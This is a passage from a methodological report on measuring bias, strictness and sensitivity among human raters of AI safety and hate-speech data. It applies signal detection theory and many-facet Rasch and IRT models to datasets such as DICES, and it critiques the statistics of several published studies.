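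The corrected value depends on how many items the rater saw. A rater with no false alarms on 20 harmless items gets a corrected rate of 0.024 (z = −1.98), while a rater with none on 100 items gets 0.005 (z = −2.58). The longer list alone therefore adds 0.6 to the second rater's d′. Analysts should correct every rater's rates, not just the extreme ones, and be wary of comparing raters who saw very different numbers of items.

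The same experiment excludes "not sure" answers when calculating d′. Doing the same in DICES, where raters could also answer "unsure", would discard many of the conversations nearest to a rater's threshold. An ordinal analysis can keep these conversations by treating "unsure" as a middle category.

### Estimating group differences with a probit model

Calculating d′ for each rater separately works poorly when raters have few items, and it ignores the fact that they all judged the same ones. Samara recommends a probit mixed model, which estimates everything from the individual ratings:

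Pr(flag) = Φ(α + βXᵢ + γGⱼ + δXᵢGⱼ + uⱼ + vⱼXᵢ + wᵢ)

Xᵢ is 1 if item i is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and Gⱼ is 1 for raters in the second group and 0 for those in the first. In the first group, α corresponds to z(F) and β to d′, so c is −(α + β/2). δ is the difference in d′ between the groups. The rater effects uⱼ and vⱼ allow individual raters to differ in threshold and sensitivity, and wᵢ accounts for items that raters flag more or less often than the label would predict.

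The group coefficient γ is the difference in z(F), but it is easy to misread as the difference in c, which is −(γ + δ/2). In the invented example, comparing group B with group A gives γ = −0.60 and δ = 0.01, so c differs by 0.60. For group C, γ is only −0.15, but δ is −0.74, so c differs by 0.52. If X is coded as −0.5 and 0.5, the group coefficient equals the difference in c with its sign reversed.

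Estimates from this model also tend to be larger than those from simple counts, because the item effects account for variation between items that lowers the count-based estimates. If items vary around the mean for their label with a standard deviation of 1, and raters don't vary, a β of 1.93 corresponds to a d′ of 1.37 from counts. A β from one study and a d′ from another therefore aren't comparable until they are converted to the same scale.

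### Costs and the best threshold

The theory also gives the best threshold for a rater who knows the costs of each error. Suppose an item has probability p of being harmful, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FA/(C_FA + C_miss)

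If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the rater should flag any item that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for flagging falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Facebook, applies the rule to a doctor who considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. The doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 20%. Both errors harm the same patient, but in content moderation the two errors usually harm different people. Wrongly removing a post mostly harms its author, while leaving an abusive post up mostly harms its readers. Someone whose group is the target of the abuse may therefore have good reason for a low threshold, even if they perceive every post as others do.

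The corresponding value of c also depends on how common harm is. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the best likelihood ratio at the threshold, β\* (unrelated to the regression coefficient), which becomes the following when correct decisions cost nothing:

β\* = [(1 − π)/π] × [C_FA/C_miss]

π is the share of items that are harmful, and the best c is ln(β\*)/d′. For a rater with group A's d′ of 1.37 and the four-to-one costs, the best c on a half-harmful set is −1.01. This rater would flag 96% of the harmful items and 63% of the harmless ones. If only 5% of items were harmful, the best c would be 1.14, and the same rater would flag 33% of the harmful items and 3% of the harmless ones.

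Raters rarely know π, especially when researchers have enriched a set with harmful material, so their expectations matter as well as their values. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that frequent exposure to discrimination may lead people to expect more of it, which would lower their threshold for reporting it.

Analysts can run the calculation backwards and infer from raters' behaviour how bad they consider each type of error. Group A acts as though a miss were 1.24 times as bad as a false alarm, and group B as though a false alarm were 1.8 times as bad as a miss. These ratios assume that the raters know half the items are harmful and adjust their thresholds fully. However, Meyer and Kuchar describe "sluggish beta", a tendency found in many experiments to adjust too little to base rates and payoffs. A rater who considers misses four times as bad as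 false alarms but makes only half the required adjustment in ln β would appear to consider them only twice as bad.

### Labeler bias at Facebook

Bakalar and colleagues use this reverse calculation to look for bias in content labelers. Labelers decide whether posts violate a written policy on bullying, and an expert in that policy judges some of the same posts. The analyst estimates d′ and t for posts by each group of authors, finds the probability of a violation at the threshold, and converts it into an implied cost ratio. Unequal ratios would mean that labelers apply a stricter standard to one group's posts. The calculation works equally well when the groups are raters rather than authors. The paper publishes no estimates from Facebook's own labelers.

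The paper rejects a direct comparison of error rates because easy posts dominate them. A group that often posts "Happy birthday!" will have a low false-alarm rate even if labelers wrongly flag many of its borderline posts. The same problem affects d′ and c, which are calculated from these rates. If we add 100 birthday greetings that nobody flags to group A's 100 harmless posts, its false-alarm rate falls from 0.30 to 0.15, its d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.88, and its c moves from −0.16 to 0.10. Labelers now appear more sensitive and less strict with group A, although they haven't changed any decision. Comparing two groups of raters on the same items largely avoids this problem, but it remains when comparing two groups of authors because their posts differ.

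Bakalar and colleagues also describe a case where the model fails. If some posts are obviously violating, some obviously benign and some truly ambiguous, the signal has three peaks, which two normal distributions cannot reproduce. In an invented example, a set has 40 clearly harmful items, 40 clearly harmless ones and 20 ambiguous ones. The experts label half of the ambiguous items harmful. Both groups of raters judge every clear item correctly, but one group flags 20% of the ambiguous items and the other flags 80%, regardless of the experts' labels.

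| Invented example | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Implied probability of harm at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that flags 20% of ambiguous items | 0.84 | 0.04 | 2.75 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Group that flags 80% of ambiguous items | 0.96 | 0.16 | 2.75 | −0.38 | 0.26 |

The analysis correctly finds a difference in threshold and none in sensitivity. But the last column is wrong because both thresholds lie among the ambiguous items, where the probability of harm is 0.5. An analyst who trusted that column would conclude that one group considers false alarms nearly three times as bad as misses and that the other considers the reverse true. The sign of a difference in c may therefore be more trustworthy than what is inferred from c about how bad each group considers the two errors.

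Low sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Bakalar and colleagues note that the posts may be difficult to label, or the labelers may care little about mistakes on a certain group's posts and rush through them. Rushing would lower d′ without necessarily changing the balance between hits and false alarms. Response times could help separate these explanations, and the paper points to drift-diffusion models, which extend signal detection to include decision time.

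### Degree of harm in DICES

The cumulative probit model that Homan and colleagues fitted to DICES is the closest thing to a signal detection analysis of AI safety ratings by demographic group. It includes effects for individual raters and conversations, and treats safe, unsure and unsafe as ordered categories. Its reference label is experts' ratings of 656 conversations as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme, rather than a binary label. Strictness corresponds to a group's overall tendency to say unsafe, and sensitivity corresponds to how much its ratings increase with the degree of harm.

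Only Indigenous raters showed an increase clearly different from that of White raters. In the model's predictions, an Indigenous rater's chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while a White rater's rose by 11 percentage points. These percentages overstate the difference in sensitivity because White raters started from a lower rate, where the same shift on the probit scale changes the percentage less.

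Homan and colleagues report the interaction as an odds ratio of 1.254, with a 95% interval from 1.028 to 1.534. This figure is an exponentiated probit coefficient, which is not really an odds ratio. The coefficient itself is 0.23 (0.03 to 0.43). If the model used R's standard coding for ordered categories, as the paper's tables suggest, Indigenous raters separated benign from extreme conversations by about 0.3 standard deviations more than White raters did. Only 10 raters were Indigenous, and the model compared seven groups with White raters. If those comparisons were independent and no real differences existed, at least one interval would still exclude zero about 30% of the time.

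The results for South Asian raters look more like strictness. In the model without interactions between race and other characteristics, their ratings were 1.15 standard deviations closer to unsafe than White raters' (0.82 to 1.51). Their ratings responded slightly more to the degree of harm than White raters' did, but this difference was uncertain, at 0.09 (−0.04 to 0.22). Black raters did not clearly differ from White raters in either respect, despite the wide gap on the lynching conversation. A gap on one conversation but not across the set would fit an item-specific shift.

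Individual raters differed more than most groups did. When the published estimates are converted to a log scale, the standard deviation of rater strictness within groups is about 0.85, while moving from a benign to an extreme conversation shifts White raters' ratings by only about 0.5. A conversation's rating could therefore depend more on who rated it than on whether experts considered it benign or extreme.

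### Perceptions of racism and sexism

Since the 1990s, social psychologists have used signal detection terms to discuss group differences in perceiving discrimination, but they have seldom measured d′ and c. Merritt attributes this partly to study design. Many studies show participants only a few scenarios, nearly all of which depict prejudice. Someone who answers yes to everything then looks perceptive, and the researchers can't calculate a meaningful false-alarm rate.

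*The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity in Perception* (Nelson, 2010), later published as *The Marley Hypothesis* (Nelson, Adams and Salter, 2013), is a well-known use of the method to measure historical knowledge. An earlier quiz could not distinguish knowledge of past racism from a readiness to believe any allegation of it, so Nelson gave 230 White and 79 Black students a quiz that mixed real events in Black history with invented ones. On the items about racism, Black students recognised 75% of the real events and White students 50%, but they accepted almost the same share of invented events (30% and 31% respectively). Average d′ was 1.44 for Black students and 0.62 for White students.

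The quiz is good evidence of a difference in knowledge within this sample. It does not measure sensitivity to present-day racism, which Nelson assessed by asking participants to rate from 1 to 7 how far each of 14 incidents was due to racism. Black students gave higher ratings, averaging 5.31 for systemic racism compared with 3.76 for the other students. Without a reference label for these incidents, the ratings can't distinguish a lower threshold from greater sensitivity. Historical knowledge accounted statistically for about a fifth of the racial gap in ratings of systemic racism and a quarter of the gap for isolated incidents.

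The replications conflict. *Ignoring History, Denying Racism* (Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues, 2018), this time comparing Black and White students from the same university, again found that White students knew less about past racism and that this helped explain their lower ratings of systemic racism. *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (Strickhouser, Zell and Harris, 2018) reported two replications elsewhere, which found a much smaller knowledge gap that was not statistically significant and could not reproduce its role in explaining racial differences. Such knowledge could plausibly help a rater recognise a reference to lynching, but these studies don't establish that it explains group differences in general.

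Jakob and colleagues apply signal detection to judgments of discrimination and know of no earlier study that separates sensitivity from response bias in them. In most of their five studies, participants learned a rule for awarding pay raises and then flagged decisions that might be biased. Decisions that broke the rule were the signal. Whether a decision harmed the employee had a small effect on sensitivity and a large effect on the criterion. Participants were more willing to suspect discrimination when a raise had been denied. This agrees with the argument that the criterion depends on which error seems worse, since overlooking an unfair denial seems worse than questioning a fair one.

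In the pilot study, men had higher sensitivity to gender discrimination than women, although Jakob and colleagues had reasons to expect the opposite because of women's experience and vigilance. Doing well on the task depends on applying a pay rule carefully, so the result may not carry over to recognising sexism in conversation. But the rule gives the researchers an unambiguous reference label, which safety annotation rarely has.

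Training can change the criterion too. König and Heine (2023), in *Learning to detect sexism*, randomly assigned 73 people to a video on subtle sexism, a video on overt sexism or a control group. Those who watched the subtle-sexism video identified more of the subtly sexist statements but were no more accurate overall, because they also called more of the other statements sexist. A project that judged rater training only by how much more harm raters caught would have counted this as a success. Jakob and colleagues criticise the study for treating the AUC as a mixture of sensitivity and bias, when it measures sensitivity alone.

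### Recent studies of moderation

There are still few signal detection studies of human harm ratings. Neighbouring fields such as misinformation research use the method. For example, Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition*, report sensitivity and response bias separately for people with different news habits. Much of the recent work closest to moderation is about the behaviour of language models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) counts a refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and a refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. It reports that system prompts, the instructions developers give a model, affected the model's readiness to refuse more than its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

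Other moderation studies publish enough to calculate d′ and c. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model labelled about 1.25 million comments posted under news articles. Against the reference labels, its hit rate was 0.651 and its false-alarm rate 0.188, which give a d′ of 1.27 and a c of 0.25. Haiku was stricter than its positive c makes it look. The published flag rate of 22.3% implies that only about 8% of the comments were toxic, so a comment at Haiku's threshold had only about a 10% probability of being toxic. That threshold would be optimal if missing a toxic comment were about nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one.

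## Estimating rater severity with a many-facet Rasch model

Signal detection analysis requires someone to decide beforehand which items are harmful. A many-facet Rasch model doesn't need that decision, because it uses the ratings themselves to estimate both how harmful each item is and how readily each rater gives high ratings. Linacre developed it in the late 1980s by extending the Rasch model to tests marked by judges.

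### From odds to severity

The model compares neighbouring answers on a rating scale, such as "no" and "unsure". Kennedy and colleagues write it as

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that rater j gives answer k to question i about conversation or comment n, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next answer down. The terms on the right are:

- θₙ, the harm of what is being rated.
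- δᵢ, the difficulty of the question. Raters need to see more harm before they say yes to a difficult question, such as whether a comment calls for genocide.
- αⱼ, the rater's severity parameter. A high value means that the rater flags less.
- τ_k, the threshold for moving from answer k−1 to answer k.

In an invented example, a conversation has a harm of 1.0 and the question has a difficulty of 0.5. The thresholds are 0.8 for moving from "no" to "unsure" and −0.8 for moving from "unsure" to "yes". A rater with a severity of 0 answers yes 61% of the time, unsure 17% and no 22%. A rater with a severity of 1 answers yes 22% of the time, unsure 17% and no 61%. The model subtracts severity at both steps, so one logit of severity divides the odds of yes against no by about 7.4 (e²) instead of 2.7 (e).

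All the terms are in logits, so they share one scale. Raising a rater's severity parameter by one logit has the same effect on their predicted ratings as making the conversation one logit less harmful. Adding the same amount to every θ and every α changes no prediction, so analysts need a constraint to fix the zero. They commonly set the average of the raters' severity parameters to zero. A rater at zero is then average for that pool, and the estimates don't show whether the pool as a whole is strict or lenient.

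The model can compare raters without a reference label because the harm of the item cancels out. Suppose raters A and B give yes/no answers to the same question about the same item. The odds that only A flags it, against only B, are

P(only A) / P(only B) = exp(θ − α_A) / exp(θ − α_B) = exp(α_B − α_A)

The question and threshold terms are the same for both raters, so they cancel too. If, in another invented example, A alone flags 60 items and B alone flags 20, the difference in severity is ln(60/20), or 1.10 logits. Calculating this difference doesn't require deciding which of those 80 items are harmful.

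### Five raters and 100 conversations

Niu and colleagues use DICES-350 for a tutorial on the method. They drew five raters and 100 conversations at random and analysed six answers per conversation: harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation, policy violations and overall safety. They scored "no" as 0, "unsure" as 1 and "yes" as 2.

A careful analyst interprets the severities last, because problems at earlier steps can make them misleading. The analyst first checks that the ratings link all the raters, which they do here because every rater judged every conversation. After fitting the model, the analyst checks whether raters use the answer categories as intended. In the tutorial, "unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm. Niu and colleagues suggest switching to yes/no or defining "unsure" more clearly.

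Merging "unsure" with yes, though, makes a rater who often gives that answer look stricter, and merging it with no makes them look more lenient. It makes sense to check whether "unsure" carries information before merging it. Kennedy and colleagues did this for their hate speech questions by confirming that comments receiving a more hateful answer also had a higher average score. A category can pass this test even if it is never the most likely answer.

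The fit statistics, outfit and infit, compare a rater's answers with the model's predictions. For each answer x, the model gives an expected value E and a variance V. Outfit is the average of (x − E)²/V over a rater's answers. Infit is the sum of (x − E)² divided by the sum of V, which gives less weight to answers where the model's prediction is nearly certain. Both have an expected value of about 1. *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics* (Linacre and Wright, 1994) gives values for typical patterns of test answers. The table below applies them to a rater who judges 16 items, listed from most to least harmful.

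| Rater's answers | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the more harmful items, with some reversals near the middle | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Flags the eight most harmful items and nothing else | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Misses the most harmful item, then flags the next eight | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Flags every other item | 4.0 | 2.3 |

A single slip on an obvious item can raise outfit sharply while barely changing infit. In *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, Linacre treats values from 0.5 to 1.5 as productive for measurement. The five DICES raters had infit between 0.89 and 1.16 and outfit between 0.59 and 0.84. Each rater therefore applied their own standard fairly consistently, even though pairs of raters agreed only 28% to 63% of the time.

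Separation reliability, the share of the variation in estimated severities that does not come from estimation error, was 0.99 in the tutorial. The related separation index, which divides the spread of the severities by their typical error, was 11.87. Niu and colleagues interpret this as at least ten distinct levels of severity, but five raters can have at most five. The index does show that the differences are large compared with the reported error. A chi-square test also rejected equal severity (450.24 on 4 degrees of freedom).

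The severity parameters ranged from −0.83 logits for the strictest rater to 1.66 for a rater who hardly flagged anything. This range of 2.49 logits corresponds to a twelvefold difference in the odds of moving up one answer category. Since there are two steps from "no" to "yes", the model implies about a 145-fold difference in the odds of "yes" against "no".

The conversations covered less of the scale than the raters did, with most estimates between −0.72 and 0.99. Changing the rater could therefore alter a rating more than changing the conversation. Homan and colleagues' estimates for all of DICES-350 and its larger companion set were consistent with this.

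### One severity for six questions

A single severity parameter makes sense only if the questions measure one thing. Niu and colleagues conclude that the six safety questions do not. They are probably right, but their analysis of the residuals is weak evidence for it. The largest common pattern in the residuals accounted for 26.98% of their variance. With six questions, this is an eigenvalue of about 1.6, meaning that the pattern has as much variance as 1.6 questions, which is below the tutorial's own guideline of 2.0 for a second dimension.

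Niu and colleagues also found that the residuals of different questions had an average correlation of −0.14, and suggested that raters treated some kinds of harm as opposites. But if the residuals are measured around a score based on the same six answers, they must nearly cancel out, which by itself makes their average correlation about −0.2 even when the questions all measure the same thing.

The conventional analyses in the same paper are more convincing. A factor analysis favoured three factors, and a one-factor model fitted badly. Agreement between raters also depended heavily on the question. The intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.62 for political affiliation and 0.03 for policy violations.

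Under the DICES rule, a rater who flags misinformation automatically produces a second yes on the overall safety question. The model treats the two as separate evidence, which makes the standard errors too small and the reliability too high. Leaving the overall question out would be safer.

When questions measure different things, a rater's severity parameter is an average that can hide large differences in strictness between questions. Suppose one rater is a logit stricter than average about misinformation and a logit more lenient about political content, and another rater has the opposite pattern. The model could give both a severity of zero, although they would often disagree. Adding more questions about misinformation would make the first rater look strict. An analyst can avoid this by fitting a separate model to each question or by letting severity vary by question.

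The R script in the paper's appendix analyses a different dataset, in which 99 of the 120 rows are random numbers. Its "residual" analysis uses the raw responses rather than residuals, so anyone adapting the script would need to rewrite that analysis to test the dimensions of a real set of ratings.

### Group differences in DICES-350

Five raters are too few to represent demographic groups. A logistic mixed model of DICES-350 extends the approach to 36,400 ratings from 104 raters, grouped as Asian, White and everyone else. It predicts whether a rater will label a conversation unsafe from the rater's race and gender, the conversation's topic, and the combinations of topic with race and gender. The model also includes a separate effect for each rater and each conversation.

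This is close to a Rasch model for yes/no answers, with the conversation effect in place of θ, but it adds the rater effect, while the tutorial's equation subtracts it. The published results also call this effect "severity", but a high value here means the rater flags more, unless someone reversed the values before reporting them.

| Raters | Rated unsafe | Difference from Asian raters (logits) | Standard error | p |
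|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian (21) | 39.1% | | | |
| Other (58) | 33.9% | −0.73 | 0.38 | 0.059 |
| White (25) | 28.7% | −1.05 | 0.47 | 0.025 |

The percentages show only how often each group answered "unsafe". Calling them detection rates presumes that the flagged conversations were harmful.

The logit differences are easy to misread because they apply only to the baseline topic, gender and sexuality, which makes up 14% of the conversations. The percentages cover all topics, and the gap between 39.1% and 28.7% is only 0.47 logits. Part of the discrepancy arises because models with rater and conversation effects give larger coefficients, but the choice of baseline topic also matters, since a different one would change the model's main effects and p-values.

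For other topics, the analyst has to add a race-by-topic term. White raters have a term of +0.68 for health (p = 0.076), which narrows their difference from Asian raters to −0.37, so they still flag less on that topic despite the positive term. Raters in the "other" group have terms of +0.57 for miscellaneous topics (p = 0.013) and +0.47 for politics (p = 0.062), which leave differences of −0.16 and −0.26.

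Most of this evidence is marginal. Seven topics and three groups produce 12 race-by-topic terms. If none of them reflected a real difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%. The model also doesn't allow the racial gap to vary across conversations on the same topic, so the standard errors for these terms are probably too small.

The coefficients may not come from all 36,400 ratings either. The results include two measures of model fit, AIC and BIC, whose difference depends only on the number of parameters k and the number of ratings n:

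BIC − AIC = k(ln n − 2)

The published BIC is 9,933.2 and the AIC is 9,716.9, a difference of 216.3. For a model with 30 parameters, that difference implies a sample size of 10,000. The most likely explanation is that the model was fitted to a subsample.

Even with every rating included, the model could not test for differences in sensitivity because it uses the same slope for every rater. An extra logit of harm raises each rater's log-odds of flagging by one logit. If one group separated harmful from harmless conversations less sharply, this could appear in the model only as a difference in overall flagging, or in flagging on particular topics.

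In a simulation based on the same ratings, average reliability rose from 62.2% for teams of three raters to 70.3% for teams of ten, and more racially diverse teams tended to be more reliable (a correlation of 0.58). But larger teams also tended to be more diverse, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of diversity. Reliability here means agreement, and a team can agree closely while applying a threshold that is too high or too low for the purpose.

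### Measuring hate speech

Kennedy and colleagues treated severity mainly as something to correct for. They wanted a hatefulness score for each comment that did not depend on which four or so raters judged it. The model estimates θ and α together, so a comment does not get a low score merely because its raters have high severity parameters and so flag less.

The ten questions ranged in difficulty from −2.62 logits, for sentiment, to 3.11, for whether a comment called for genocide. Questions this far apart can distinguish among mildly hostile comments as well as among extreme ones. Infit for the questions was between 0.85 and 1.10, and outfit between 0.89 and 1.19. Kennedy and colleagues reached these values after four rounds of fitting, in which they removed low-quality raters and merged answer options that raters had trouble telling apart.

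Separation reliability was 0.94 for both comments and raters. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because one person's ten answers about a comment are not independent. Someone who finds a comment insulting will nearly always find it disrespectful too, and answers to those two questions had a correlation of 0.89. Kennedy and colleagues expected a model that allows for this dependence to estimate reliability more accurately.

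They also checked the scale against reference comments that they had sorted in advance into levels of hatefulness. Average scores rose from level to level as planned, but hostility and dehumanisation had similar averages, as did violence and genocide. The scale therefore reproduced the general order better than the finer distinctions.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that agreement between raters matters less once the model accounts for severity, because two raters with very different severity parameters should give different answers, and each only needs to be consistent. This is a good reason not to discard raters merely for disagreeing. It is harder to decide whether to correct the scores for severity. Kennedy and colleagues describe severity as "survey interpretation bias", but a rater may flag more because they understand a slur that others miss, and the correction would then remove some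 of that knowledge from the scores.

### Severity scores and stereotypes

Rasch scores can also help explain why raters differ. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 US adults to label 56 posts from the social network Gab as hate speech or not. Seven posts mentioned each of eight groups, including women, immigrants and Muslims. Participants also rated a typical member of each group on traits that indicate perceived competence and warmth.

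The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to the seven posts about each group, which gave every participant eight scores. They call each score "tendency". A higher value means the person flags more posts, so its sign is the reverse of Kennedy and colleagues' severity parameter. They assumed no correct answers.

Participants flagged more posts about groups they considered more competent. Each extra point on the eight-point competence scale was associated with a tendency to flag that was 0.07 logits higher (standard error 0.013). The difference between the two ends of the scale is about half a logit, which multiplies the odds of flagging by about 1.6. Perceived warmth had no clear association with flagging.

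Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe these participants as more "sensitive or alert" to hate against groups they see as competent. In this report's terms, the finding concerns strictness or perceived harm. It doesn't show that participants were better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones, because the analysis has neither reference labels nor a slope for each participant.

The individual scores are also coarse. When everyone judges the same posts, a person's score in a Rasch model depends only on how many posts they flag, so seven posts allow only eight different scores, each with a standard error of at least 0.76 logits. Averaging over 857 people can reveal a small association despite this noise, but one person's eight scores are weak evidence about that person.

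An earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), reports the opposite association among trained annotators. In a larger set of Gab posts, they were less likely to apply a hate label to posts mentioning groups that English text associates with competence. Both results can be true, because the trained annotators saw different posts about each group, and the posts about supposedly competent groups may have been less hateful. That analysis also took its stereotypes from patterns in language rather than from the annotators' own views.

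### When raters are not equally sensitive

Kennedy and colleagues chose a model without slope parameters because questions with different slopes have no single order of difficulty. Their curves cross, so one question can be harder than another for mild comments but easier for hateful ones. This argument is about survey questions, but it also applies to raters. If rater A's log-odds of flagging rise more slowly with harm than rater B's, A can be stricter than B on mild items and more lenient on harmful ones.

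This is a good argument for wanting raters to have equal slopes, but it does not make the slopes equal. When they differ, the item's harm no longer cancels out when we compare two raters. The next table uses other people's ratings to divide the 60 items that only A flagged and the 20 that only B flagged into milder and more harmful items.

| Invented example | Only A flags | Only B flags | Estimated difference in severity, B minus A (logits) |
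|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity, milder items | 30 | 10 | 1.10 |
| Equal sensitivity, more harmful items | 30 | 10 | 1.10 |
| A less sensitive, milder items | 52 | 4 | 2.56 |
| A less sensitive, more harmful items | 8 | 16 | −0.69 |

The totals are the same in both cases, so analyzing all the items together would give the same difference of 1.10 logits. If A is less sensitive, that figure is an average over this mix of items. With more of the harmful items in the set, A could appear to be the more lenient rater.

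Unequal sensitivity also affects infit and outfit. The values below assume yes/no ratings and a model that gives every rater a slope of 1. The items are spaced evenly around the rater's threshold, extending three logits on either side in the wide set and one logit on either side in the narrow set.

| Rater's true slope (calculated example) | Infit, wide set | Outfit, wide set | Infit, narrow set |
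|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (more sensitive) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (less sensitive) | 1.61 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| 0 (answers at random) | 2.71 | 4.54 | 1.33 |

On the wide set, a rater with half the usual sensitivity has an infit of 1.61, which is above Linacre's upper guideline of 1.5 but below Kennedy and colleagues' cutoff of 1.9. On the narrow set, even random answers produce an infit of only 1.33. The conversations in the DICES tutorial covered less than two logits, so its good infit values are only weak evidence of equal sensitivity. A group with unusual sensitivity is even harder to detect when it makes up much of the pool, because its ratings pull the common slope towards its own and reduce its misfit.

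Unusual values can also have other causes. Linacre, in *Diagnosing Misfit*, associates high values for judges with overuse of the extreme categories and low values with overuse of the middle ones. A low infit may therefore come from a cautious rater who keeps to the middle of the scale rather than a perceptive one. A high infit may come from a consistent rater who reacts strongly to one kind of content. Plotting a rater's flag rate against the harm estimated from everyone else's ratings can help, because low sensitivity flattens the whole curve, while a reaction to one topic should appear mainly on items about that topic.

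## Letting raters differ in sensitivity as well as severity

Infit can hint that a rater separates harmful from harmless items unusually well or badly, but it doesn't measure the difference. Measuring it takes a second parameter for each rater. For yes/no ratings, the model becomes

logit P = aⱼ(θₙ − bⱼ)

Here θₙ is the harm of item n, and bⱼ is rater j's decision threshold, the harm at which the rater flags half the time. A rater with a high bⱼ flags less. The slope aⱼ is the rater's sensitivity, which determines how fast the log-odds of flagging rise with harm. The Rasch model is the special case in which all slopes are equal.

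The slope is closely related to d′. If the logistic curve is replaced with a normal one, aⱼ equals rater j's d′ for two items one unit of harm apart. As in a Rasch model, the harm scale comes from the ratings, so the slope measures how well a rater follows the ordering supported by the whole pool. A careless rater gets a low slope, and so does a careful rater who orders the items by a different idea of harm.

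Slopes are also relative, because doubling every θ and every b while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore have to fix the unit, for example by setting the standard deviation of θ to 1.

### Two curves that cross

In an invented example, two groups have the same threshold, b = 0.5, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 1. The more sensitive group flags a mild item (θ = −1) 5% of the time, and the less sensitive group flags it 18% of the time. For a severe item (θ = 2), the figures are 95% and 82%. The curves cross at θ = 0.5, where both groups flag half the time.

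Which group looks stricter therefore depends on the items. The next table compares one rater from each group on the same 100 items, some at θ = −1 and the rest at θ = 2. The last column shows the difference a Rasch analysis would find by comparing the items that only one of the two raters flags.

| Invented example: item set | Flagged, slope 2 | Flagged, slope 1 | Rasch severity, slope 2 minus slope 1 (logits; high severity = flags less) |
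|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mild, 20 severe | 23 | 31 | 0.80 |
| 50 mild, 50 severe | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 mild, 80 severe | 77 | 69 | −0.80 |

The less sensitive rater seems stricter by 0.8 logits on the mostly mild set and more lenient by the same amount on the mostly severe set. Both raters have the same threshold, so neither gap is real. More ratings of the same mix would only make the estimate of the false gap more precise.

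Even with slopes in the model, an analyst who misreads the parameters can find a false gap in strictness. Some papers write the model as aⱼθₙ − gⱼ and call gⱼ the threshold or severity. In the example, g is 1.0 for the more sensitive group and 0.5 for the other, which looks like a large difference in strictness, but dividing each g by its slope gives 0.5 for both. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) uses this form, so its severity parameters need the same division before anyone compares raters on the harm scale.

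### Slopes for graded ratings

With a scale of several points, each rater has several thresholds, and the models differ in how freely these can move. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, compare the main options. One is a graded response model with rater parameters, which works with the probability of scoring above a given category:

logit P(score > k) = αᵢαᵣ(θ − bᵢₖ − εᵣ)

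αᵣ is the slope of rater r, which the paper calls consistency, and εᵣ is the rater's severity (a high value means lower scores). The question being answered has its own slope αᵢ and thresholds bᵢₖ. Because the thresholds belong to the question, a strict rater's thresholds all move down together and keep their spacing.

Uto and Ueno's own model, the generalized many-facet Rasch model, compares neighbouring categories instead and gives each rater their own spacing:

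log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = αᵣαᵢ(θ − βᵢ − βᵣ − dᵣₖ)

βᵢ is the difficulty of the question, βᵣ is the rater's severity (again, high means lower scores), and the steps dᵣₖ describe how the rater uses the categories. Setting all the slopes to 1 turns it back into a many-facet Rasch model with rater-specific thresholds.

Uto and Ueno tried the model on essays by 34 university students, who also graded one another's essays. They then asked ten more students to grade in particular ways. Two were to grade strictly, one was to grade leniently, four were to overuse certain categories, and three were to spend no more than 15 seconds reading each essay. The estimates correctly identified the strict and lenient graders and those who overused categories. But the three who rushed did not have low slopes, so an ordinary slope does not prove that a rater read carefully. Perhaps 15 seconds is enough to see roughly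 how good a student essay is.

A rater's severity can also vary from one conversation to the next, which a slope only partly describes. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) gives each rater a slope and also a severity that varies at random between rated subjects. In safety annotation, such a rater might distinguish degrees of harm sharply but judge one conversation leniently and the next harshly. With only one rating per conversation, this variation is hard to tell from a low slope. By a standard approximation, a rater with a slope of 2 whose threshold varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 has an average curve with a slope of about 1. Asking several questions about each conversation can separate the two, because a shift in severity should affect all the rater's answers about that conversation.

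The same model lets slopes change during a session, as raters learn or tire, and lets a rating depend on the previous item. For example, a mild insult may look milder after an explicit threat. Analyzing these effects requires the order in which each rater saw the items, which is easy to record during collection but usually impossible to recover later.

### Ideal ratings and confusion matrices

When several people answer the same question about one chatbot reply, anything peculiar to that reply and question affects all their answers. But many-facet models treat the answers as independent evidence about harm. *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items* (Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues, 2021) explains that this overstates how reliable the resulting scores are.

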